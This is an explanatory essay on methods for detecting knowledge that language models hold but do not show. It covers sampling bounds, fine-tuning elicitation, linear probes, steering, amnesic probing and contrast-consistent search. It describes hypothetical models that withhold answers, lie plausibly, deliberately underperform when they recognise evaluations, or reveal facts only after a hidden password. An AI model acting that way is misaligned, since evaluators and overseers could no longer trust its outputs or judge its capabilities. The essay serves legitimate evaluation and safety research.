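# Black-box tests and white-box probes for finding what a language model knows but does not show

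## Two ways to test what a model knows

A large language model is a program that continues text, and nobody can look up what it has learned. People who need to know, such as a developer deciding on a release or an outside auditor checking a safety claim, can test the model in two ways. Black-box evaluation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, in which an evaluator asks a question and grades the answer. White-box probing reads or changes the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Both are useful because a model can give a wrong answer for several reasons, and the text alone may not show which.

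*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Suppose four language models all give the same wrong answer: "The Stone Roses played their first gig there."

The untaught model never learned the fact, perhaps because its training text hardly mentioned the club. The stuck model has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked directly, though it writes "Oasis" when given an encyclopedia article that stops just before the band's name. The withholding model can retrieve the answer but does not state it, because of an instruction, its training or a strategy. The scrubbed model used to answer correctly, until its developer put it through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge.

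A grader marks all four replies wrong without learning why each model failed. Calderon and colleagues point out that accuracy scores lump untaught and stuck models together, even though the untaught model needs more data or a larger size and the stuck one needs to use its stored facts better. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, makes the same complaint about hiding, since a model that conceals an answer and a model that never had it can produce the same wrong output. The difference hardly matters for a question about a rock band, but it matters a good deal for a step in the production of a pathogen. There, a failed test is reassuring if the model is untaught but misleading if it is withholding the answer, because anyone who finds the right prompt may get it. If the model was scrubbed, whether the failure is reassuring depends on whether the removal worked.

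### How a model arrives at its words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. Anything the stuck model has stored about Oasis is in its weights.

The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer takes in a long list of numbers, adjusts it and passes it on. The list at a given layer and token is called the activation. The model uses the same weights for every prompt but computes new activations each time, so a fact can be stored in the weights without affecting the activations on a particular prompt.

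After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into output probabilities that add up to one. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i. Evaluators often work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At 0, the program always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. Sampled text can therefore miss answers that have a low probability. Suppose the stuck model gives "Oasis", treated as one token, a probability of 2%. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers per question, and eight draws at temperature 1 would miss "Oasis"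 about 85% of the time. An evaluator who can see the probabilities finds the 2% in a single query. It is less clear whether 2% reflects knowledge, since the untaught model might give a famous band that much as a guess.

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant, to make the assistant refuse certain requests, and to carry out unlearning. Evaluators instead use it to bring out abilities that prompts have failed to reveal.

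### Tools that read the activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from an activation h. The researcher fits W and b on labelled examples and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, this means finding one direction in activation space and measuring how far along it each activation lies. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that language models represent features as such directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a probe can predict well without having found anything the model itself uses.

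The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the conversion the model normally applies only after its last layer. This produces a ranking of likely next tokens at that depth and requires no training. If "Oasis" ranked near the top halfway through the withholding model but much lower by the last layer, an auditor would have reason to be suspicious. The logit lens can produce gibberish at early layers, and a later variant, the tuned lens, adds a fitted correction for each layer.

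A researcher using a probe must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of features. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for, often from the texts that activate it most strongly. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) refers to evaluations in which these features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

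Steering changes a model's activations, whereas the other tools only read them. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and the number α sets the strength of the change. If adding αv changes the model's answer and adding equally large vectors in random directions does not, then the direction of v plausibly plays a part in the computation, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

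To check any of these tools, researchers need a case where they already know the truth, so they build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden property. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. They acknowledge that their secrets come from a single round of fine-tuning, and that secrets that arise more naturally during a long training process may spread more widely through the model and be harder to read.

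Most detectors produce a score, and the usual measure of how good the scores are is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a detector of withholding has an AUC of 0.8 and compares pairs of wrong answers, one from the withholding model and one from the untaught model. It will give the withholding model's answer the higher score in about 80 of every 100 pairs. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold an auditor chooses for flagging an answer, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

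### Older versions of the problem

The distinction between knowing and showing predates language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, its use in actual situations, which memory limits, distraction and slips also affect. A grammar in his sense describes "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge", but the linguist still has to infer it from performance, roughly as a black-box evaluator does. In 1959, the psychologist David Lykken had tried a different approach, a test for guilty knowledge that Dingeto has now adapted to language models. Lykken had students act out a mock murder, a mock theft, both or neither. He then read them multiple-choice questions, such as which unusual object had been in the room, and measured the electrical response of their skin to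 each answer. The students did not have to reply, because the test was designed to detect recognition rather than lying. It flagged 44 of 50 interrogations of guilty students and none of the 48 interrogations of innocent ones. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without influencing it. In ResNet-50, an image model, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, so the information must have become easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio also probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. Its random layers still cut the error from 8% to 2%,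 an early sign that a good probe reading does not by itself prove that a network has learned something.

### Access and method

"Black-box" and "white-box" can describe either a kind of test or a kind of access, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, run them and study the outputs. White-box access lets an auditor fine-tune the model and inspect the whole system, including the weights, the activations, and the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. The paper's chart of techniques shows that an auditor with white-box access can still use test sets, hand-written attacks and every other technique that needs only queries.

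Comparing auditors who have white-box access with auditors who don't is therefore a poor way to judge probes. The auditors with more access should win, but they might do so with a prompt rather than a probe. It is more useful to give the same auditor both kinds of method on the same model and measure what each one adds. Cywiński and colleagues did this with a second language model as the auditor. It first tried to guess the secret from only a prompt and the reply. They then gave it the output of one technique at a time, some black-box and some white-box, and recorded how much its success rate rose. Dingeto likewise scored one detector that used internal states, another that used black-box cues and, for some of the models, a third that combined them.

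In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access to log-probabilities and logits as grey-box, the level between black-box and white-box, along with fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. They count fine-tuning as white-box only if the evaluator can use a custom loss function (the formula that defines what training rewards). Casper and colleagues also classify access to probabilities as grey-box, but in their chart fine-tuning requires at least what they call de facto white-box access, which lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy the weights.

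Charnock and colleagues seem to be right about this, at least for ordinary fine-tuning. Some companies sell it as a service, and the customer supplies examples and gets back a changed model without seeing any activations. As a method, fine-tuning is still an odd hybrid, because it alters the inside of the model but the evaluator then goes back to reading text. A test that uses token probabilities is black-box in method, whatever access it requires, because they only give a fuller view of the output. Fine-tuning can also teach the model the answer being tested for, which isn't a risk with a prompt that leaves the answer out. If the examples mention the Boardwalk gig, even the untaught model will learn about Oasis.

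The term "black-box access" covers different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues include reading the model's raw reasoning text, querying a version without harmlessness training, and switching off safety filters. Cywiński and colleagues include prefilling, where the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. A public chat window may offer none of these. A report that a model failed a black-box test is hard to interpret unless it states which of these kinds of access the evaluator had, and for how long.

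*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Charnock and colleagues (January 2026) found that external evaluators of the most advanced models were often limited to black-box access and had days rather than weeks. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have some reason to limit access, since even log-probabilities can help a competitor reconstruct details of a model's architecture.

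Evidence about the two methods tends to come from different models. Calderon and colleagues wanted to cover systems such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, whose weights are closed to most researchers, so they defined stored knowledge purely by behaviour. They also regard it as an open question how reliably the internal methods capture whether a model has stored a fact. Cywiński and colleagues needed the activations, so they worked with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. Dingeto's main model was also a Gemma 2 9B. These open models are far smaller and weaker than the ones whose hidden abilities worry people most. There has been little public testing of how well the white-box results carry over to those larger systems.

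## What it means for knowledge to be behaviourally inaccessible

An evaluator who asks the stuck model about the Boardwalk club and gets "The Stone Roses" has learned only that one question, asked once, did not bring out the right answer. A different question or another attempt might. But a right answer that appears only after many attempts may be due to chance rather than knowledge. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes an imaginary program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with equal probability. Given enough attempts, UNIFORM will answer any question correctly. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "Oasis" is one of them, 300,000 one-token attempts give it a 95% chance of producing "Oasis" at least once.

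Knowledge is behaviourally accessible or inaccessible only relative to a set of elicitation methods M, a budget B and a success threshold δ. Elicitation is any effort to make a model show its best performance or reveal what it knows. Let p_m(q) be the probability that method m gets a correct answer to question q. The answer is inaccessible if p_m(q) < δ for every m in M that stays within B. The budget may be a number of samples, an evaluator's working hours or an amount of computing for further training.

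"Behaviourally inaccessible" has no fixed meaning without these details. Suppose again that the stuck model answers "Oasis" 2% of the time. The answer is inaccessible to an evaluator who asks once and wants better than even odds. But if the evaluator draws 200 samples and looks for "Oasis" among them, it will appear at least once 98% of the time, so the answer is accessible by that method.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task. Success counts as practically impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and as reliable above the much higher one, which rules out lucky guesses. Between the two, results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Someone who wants dependable help needs the higher threshold. But for a step in making a pathogen, an answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts may be enough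 to do harm, so a claim of inaccessibility should use a threshold near the lower one. Harding and Sharadin also let the threshold depend on the capability, since a single success may matter for something like hate speech.

An evaluator also has to say what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin define the model as its weights and architecture, and treat the prompt, the sampling method and any safety filters as background conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adds the model's tools and its limits on tokens or queries to those conditions.

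### The elicitation ladder

A subject may fail a test because the test does not suit it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read. Evaluators of language models can try a series of stronger methods before they attribute a failure to the model.

The weakest test takes only one answer to each question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three open models about 1,700 hard questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. On average, a single answer at temperature 0 was right 21.2% of the time, and the most common of 1,000 sampled answers was right 22.0% of the time. Yet for 44.3% of the questions, at least one sample was correct. An evaluator with an answer key would therefore find correct answers to about twice as many questions as a user who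 has to pick one answer without it, though the paper suggests that some of the extra correct answers were guesses. A definition of behaviourally inaccessible knowledge should also specify whether a method may use the answer key.

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can rank candidate answers without waiting for the model to generate them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. This product tends to penalise long answers, so evaluators sometimes use the geometric mean per token. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest product was right 22.3% of the time, slightly better than the temperature-0 answer, because picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely answer overall.

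An evaluator can often learn more by showing the model a candidate answer, asking whether it is correct, and measuring the probability of the word "True". Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 as an answer and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98, but it did the same for "BMW Group". Across all 12 combinations of model and question type, this method still ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than either form of output probability did. Because the evaluator supplies the answer, the method tests recognition rather than recall. The evaluator also has to include plausible wrong candidates, because otherwise a model that always answers "True" would seem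 to know everything.

Another approach is to imitate the training text that probably contained the fact. This led the stuck model to write "Oasis" at the end of an encyclopedia article. Imitating the text can matter because a model that learned a fact in one order may not be able to state it in the other. But the article may give the answer away. If it mentions Manchester and two quarrelling brothers, the untaught model also has a good chance of writing "Oasis".

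Reasoning before answering has a similar problem. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so it may first recall that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and then recall which bands started there. Harding and Sharadin argue that worked examples in the prompt help a model settle on the intended task, while reasoning raises its chance of success once it is doing that task. But the untaught model could also reason its way to a shortlist of Manchester bands and guess. An evaluator has to allow for this when testing whether a fact is stored, but not when testing only whether the system can produce a dangerous answer, because an attacker can use a correct answer whether the model recalled it or deduced it.

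Fine-tuning, which changes the model under test, is at the top of the ladder.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose an evaluator draws n independent samples and none is correct. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on p, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n.

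After 1,000 failures, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would give about 3,000 correct answers in a million attempts. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes about three million failures. Calderon and colleagues had only eight samples per question, so if all eight fail, the upper bound is 31%.

The bound holds only if the samples are independent and the grader recognises a correct answer. At temperature 0, repeating one prompt a thousand times normally gives the same answer each time, so the repeats count as one sample. More importantly, if every sample comes from the same prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt.

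Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, treats a score as true ability plus random error. For language models, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, add terms for the phrasing of the question, settings such as temperature, and the surrounding context, because each can shift performance systematically. Taking more samples averages out the random error but not these shifts. Most benchmarks give each question one hand-written phrasing. Benchmark writers do not draw these phrasings from the full range of natural ones, so even if the effects of phrasing average to zero over that range, they may not do so in a benchmark.

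Suppose one phrasing in 500 always gets the answer and the rest never do. An evaluator who picks one phrasing at random and samples it 1,000 times will almost certainly never see the answer. One who tries 1,000 random phrasings once each has an 86% chance of finding one that works. If all 1,000 fail, the bound of 0.3% applies to the average success rate across the phrasings the evaluator drew from. Even that bound may understate the risk, because an attacker doesn't choose phrasings at random and will keep using any that works.

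An evaluator can use token probabilities to calculate the chance of a given answer without sampling, even if that chance is one in a billion. This gives only a lower limit on the success rate for one prompt, because the model might express the same answer in words that the evaluator did not list.

### When training reveals and when it teaches

If a model fails before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards, it may already have had the ability, or fine-tuning may have added it. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, because fine-tuning and ordinary training differ only in degree. They add that if fine-tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. The amount of computation could also be used to measure how hard the ability was to elicit.

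A model might fail all 500 questions on a test of translation into Welsh, then get 450 right after the evaluator fine-tunes it on one translated sentence. One sentence cannot contain the vocabulary and grammar needed for 450 correct answers, so the model must have learned most of its Welsh before the fine-tuning. If the evaluator had used 50,000 translated sentences, the model could have learned its Welsh from them.

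The number of examples is still not a reliable guide by itself. A single example can reveal the fact being tested, as with the Boardwalk gig. A model might also need thousands of examples to overcome a persistent habit of refusing, without learning any Welsh from them.

A control model would separate the two explanations. In the Welsh case, it would be a model of the same design, trained on the same text with the Welsh removed. The evaluator gives both models the same fine-tuning and tests them after one example, ten, a hundred and so on. If they improve at the same pace, both are learning from the examples. If the original improves far more after one example, it was drawing on something that the control lacked.

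Such a control costs about as much as training the original model, so evaluators of large models will usually need substitutes. When testing for facts, they can keep the tested answers out of the examples. They can also include questions about events after the model's training data ends, where any improvement must come from better guessing or formatting. Keeping test questions out of the examples helps less when testing for skills, because a model that practises some sums learns to do others.

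It is harder to tell whether training taught a skill or revealed it when the skill consists of many smaller ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* examines this problem in reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, a common way to train models to reason. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the proof 0.08% of the time, and an evaluator who drew 1,000 samples would have a 45% chance of seeing no success. If training raises each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 82% of the time, without having learned any step it could not already take. This could be called either teaching or revealing, but an evaluator who had reported the ability as absent would have badly misjudged how close the model was to having it.

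### Whether a model would succeed if it tried

Harding and Sharadin wanted to define a capability without tying it to any one test. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, under some background conditions, the model must reliably get the task right whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at that task. They count only outputs directed at the task because a right answer can be a coincidence. A model that follows the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" will give the correct sum without adding the two numbers.

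Harding and Sharadin judge whether a model is "trying" to add by its behaviour, without implying that it has a will or an intention. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the evaluator changes 23 to 24, and should stay the same when "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check, measures success on the rest, and repeats the process under several sets of background conditions.

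This works well for refusals, which don't count as failures because they are not attempts. It also fits what seems to happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but mostly leaves its ability to do them intact, since clever prompts or a little further training can restore the harmful behaviour.

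A withholding model that gives false answers is more of a problem. Its answer, "The Stone Roses", might well change when the evaluator names a different club but not when they reword the question. The evaluator would then treat the answer as a real attempt and count the failure as evidence against the model's ability. Harding and Sharadin could reply that a policy of lying best explains the answer. An evaluator might notice such a policy if the model's answer to every sum were one too high, but plausible mistakes with no pattern would be much harder to spot. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone does not determine which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

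On the simplest philosophical account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the counterexample of a glass in packing material, which is still fragile but would not break. Philosophers say that the packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to a safety filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the deployed system lacks it.

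*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) discusses finkish dispositions, which "straight away vanish if put to the test". Its example is a fragile glass that a sorcerer will toughen by magic the moment anything strikes it. A lack of a disposition can also be finkish, if the test creates what it was meant to detect. Fine-tuning the untaught model on the Boardwalk gig is such a test, because it creates the knowledge it was meant to detect. By contrast, a model that recognises an evaluation and answers badly has lost nothing from its weights, so its knowledge is masked.

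Lewis proposed that, roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with a blow to break it, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. This handles the sorcerer case but not the packed glass, which keeps its structure and still does not break. Choi and Gundersen instead specify the conditions more fully, so that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. The relative definition of inaccessibility similarly ties each claim about a language model to stated methods. A drawback of this approach for glass is that two identical glasses can have different dispositions because one is in a box. The equivalent result seems tolerable for a model, provided the evaluator reports on both the deployed system and the bare weights, since a thief who copies the weights can run them without the filter.

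The comparison is less helpful when the obstacle lies inside the model. Handfield argues in *Unfinkable dispositions* that nothing intrinsic to an object can act as a fink for its dispositions, though other philosophers disagree. Safety training might be so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin concede that such training seems to have removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. They suggest repairing the account by requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. An action is more available the more probability the model gives to outputs that carry it out. But that probability depends on the prompt, so the repaired account still needs a set of methods and a threshold below which an action counts as unavailable.

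### Hard to find and impossible to find

Suppose the scrubbed model still stores the name "Oasis", but unlearning has zeroed the only weight through which the name could affect later layers. Its output probabilities on every possible prompt are then the same as those of a model that never stored the name, so no black-box test can tell the two models apart, however many prompts it uses.

If the stored name changes the output on even one prompt, some black-box test would reveal it. If a model says "Oasis" only after a particular ten-token password, the name is accessible in principle, because prompts have a maximum length and an evaluator with unlimited time could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, so in practice nobody will find the password by guessing.

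Whether an evaluator can detect a change in the output also depends on how much of the output they can see. At temperature 0, a difference in the probabilities doesn't affect the text unless it changes which token is most probable. With sampled text, the evaluator can miss differences that are too small to detect in the number of samples drawn. Some sampling methods also discard all but the most probable tokens, so an unlikely answer never appears. The full probabilities would show all of these differences if the evaluator used the right prompt.

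Fine-tuning can reach knowledge that no prompt can, because it could restore the zeroed connection. This hardly matters for a model that stays behind a company's interface with its weights fixed, since a name that affects no output cannot help anyone. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, so an evaluator who calls a fact inaccessible without trying fine-tuning has tested a weaker set of methods than the model's users have available.

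## What it means for knowledge to be internally represented

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the withholding model, using true and false statements about bands, and the probe then classifies "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club" as true. The researcher could claim that a simple classifier can decode the statement's truth from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to compute its output. A third is that the model believes the statement, meaning that it takes the statement to be true.

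To show that information can be decoded, a researcher only needs a probe that is accurate on statements outside its training set. To show that the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Belief is harder to define, but it requires use and also a probe reading that stays the same when the researcher rewords the statement. A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. For example, if unlearning has only cut the name "Oasis" off from the scrubbed model's later layers, a probe on an earlier layer might still decode it.

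### Usable information

Decoding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the input text already contains all the information a probe could find in the activations. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function t to X can't increase it, so I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). If X is a statement and Y is its truth value, then t(X) can be the activations a model computes from that statement. Anyone with a complete list of true statements could look up Y from X. The untaught model's activations carry as much information about Y as the statement does, provided that different statements produce different activations. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a model that learned about the Boardwalk from one that didn't.

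Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent to illustrate the problem. An analyst with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so in theory they are highly informative about the opponent's plans. In practice, an analyst with limited computing power learns almost nothing from them.

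Xu and colleagues propose counting only the information that a limited observer can use. Let V be the set of predictors available to the observer, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve,

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. The usable information is

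I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means that the observer sees nothing.

For example, suppose half the statements in a set are true. An observer who sees nothing can guess with only 50% accuracy, so the uncertainty is 1 bit per statement. If the best linear probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct label, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations hold about 0.85 bits of information per statement that a linear probe can use. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

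Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with computation, as it does when someone decrypts a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information easier to use without adding any. The layers of a language model can do the same. If a model has learned which band played where, its weights can turn a sentence about this into activations that a linear classifier can use to determine whether the sentence is true.

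The choice of V also affects what a failed probe means. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may contain a lot of information about a label but offer little usable information because the encoding is highly nonlinear. For example, a model might mark a statement as true by giving two numbers in the activation the same sign, and as false by giving them opposite signs. A linear probe might do no better than chance, while a small neural network could easily learn the rule. A failed linear probe therefore rules out only information that linear probes can find, just as a failed prompt tells us little about what other prompts would reveal.

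### Control tasks

A more powerful probe creates the opposite problem, because it may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model that represents each word as a vector. Their probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same in all sentences. No rule connects words to random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

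A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have got most of its score on parts of speech by memorising words. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

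Results on the control task depend on the activations as well as the probe. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but were less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word may be easier to read from the first layer, which would make memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels do not guarantee that the activations contain nothing useful for the control task. Its own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

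For a truth probe, the control should test for whatever shortcut the probe is likely to use. If most true statements in the training set name famous bands, the Boardwalk statement might score highly only because Oasis is famous. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch them in. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

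Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues ran linear probes on more than 50 language models, checked them with control tasks, and used the scores to approximate each model's linguistic competence in Chomsky's sense. This may be reasonable for ranking models, but removal experiments cast doubt on the scores as evidence of how a model produces its words.

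### Removing a feature and steering along it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the classifier used. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing each activation h with h − (w·h)w. They repeated this on the altered activations until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations.

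A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed parts of speech, which a probe could identify with 90% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property changed BERT's accuracy, though six is a small sample.

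Removing many directions lowers accuracy to some extent, whichever ones are removed. Erasing the detailed parts of speech removed 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions also lowered accuracy, but only to 56.5%. The case is much weaker for dependency labels, which describe how each word relates grammatically to another. Erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. When Elazar and colleagues gave the dependency labels back to the model and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had evidently removed other information too.

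The result for phrases also has limits. It comes from altering BERT's final activations, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, which they examined in a separate analysis of its layers. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The procedure also removes only what linear classifiers can detect, so later computation might still use the same property in a nonlinear form.

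Unlike removal, steering tests whether adding a direction to the activations can change the output. Success doesn't show that the model needs that direction or normally uses it. Later layers might respond to the added vector even if the model usually works out its answers another way, and a large vector may push the activations far outside the range that ordinary text produces.

To test whether a model needs a direction in its activations, a researcher has to remove the direction and see whether the model performs worse. But a model that stores the same information along two directions may perform just as well after losing one. The evidence that a model uses a direction is strongest when removing it disrupts the model's answers and restoring its original value brings them back.

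### Eliciting latent knowledge

A truth probe may also learn what people would say rather than what the model knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera so the diamond still appears to be there. The system's internal state may contain the fact that the diamond is gone, even though a person watching the screen would say it was safe.

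Suppose the developers train a reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the correct answers for training. A reporter that translates what the system knows will do well on these questions, but so will one that works out what a person watching the cameras would say. The two give different answers only when people are fooled, and in those cases the developers have no correct labels. More labels of the same kind don't help, because both reporters' answers would match them.

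Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and produces two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". The model processes both. The researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply read the last word. They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability p of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

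[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. By itself, this term would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time. The second term prevents this by penalising pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. If the question is whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and a fully confident, consistent answer (1 and 0) gives zero.

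The probe's training loss can be zero even if the probe has the true and false answers swapped. To score the method, Burns and colleagues chose whichever of the two labellings gave the higher accuracy, which requires some knowledge of the answers, though they also describe a way to choose in principle without labels. Over ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated output probabilities and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to test whether the models would imitate the errors. Most did not, but the output accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe remained accurate at 83.8%. This result comes closest to separating what a model knows from what it outputs, although it rests on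 one model.

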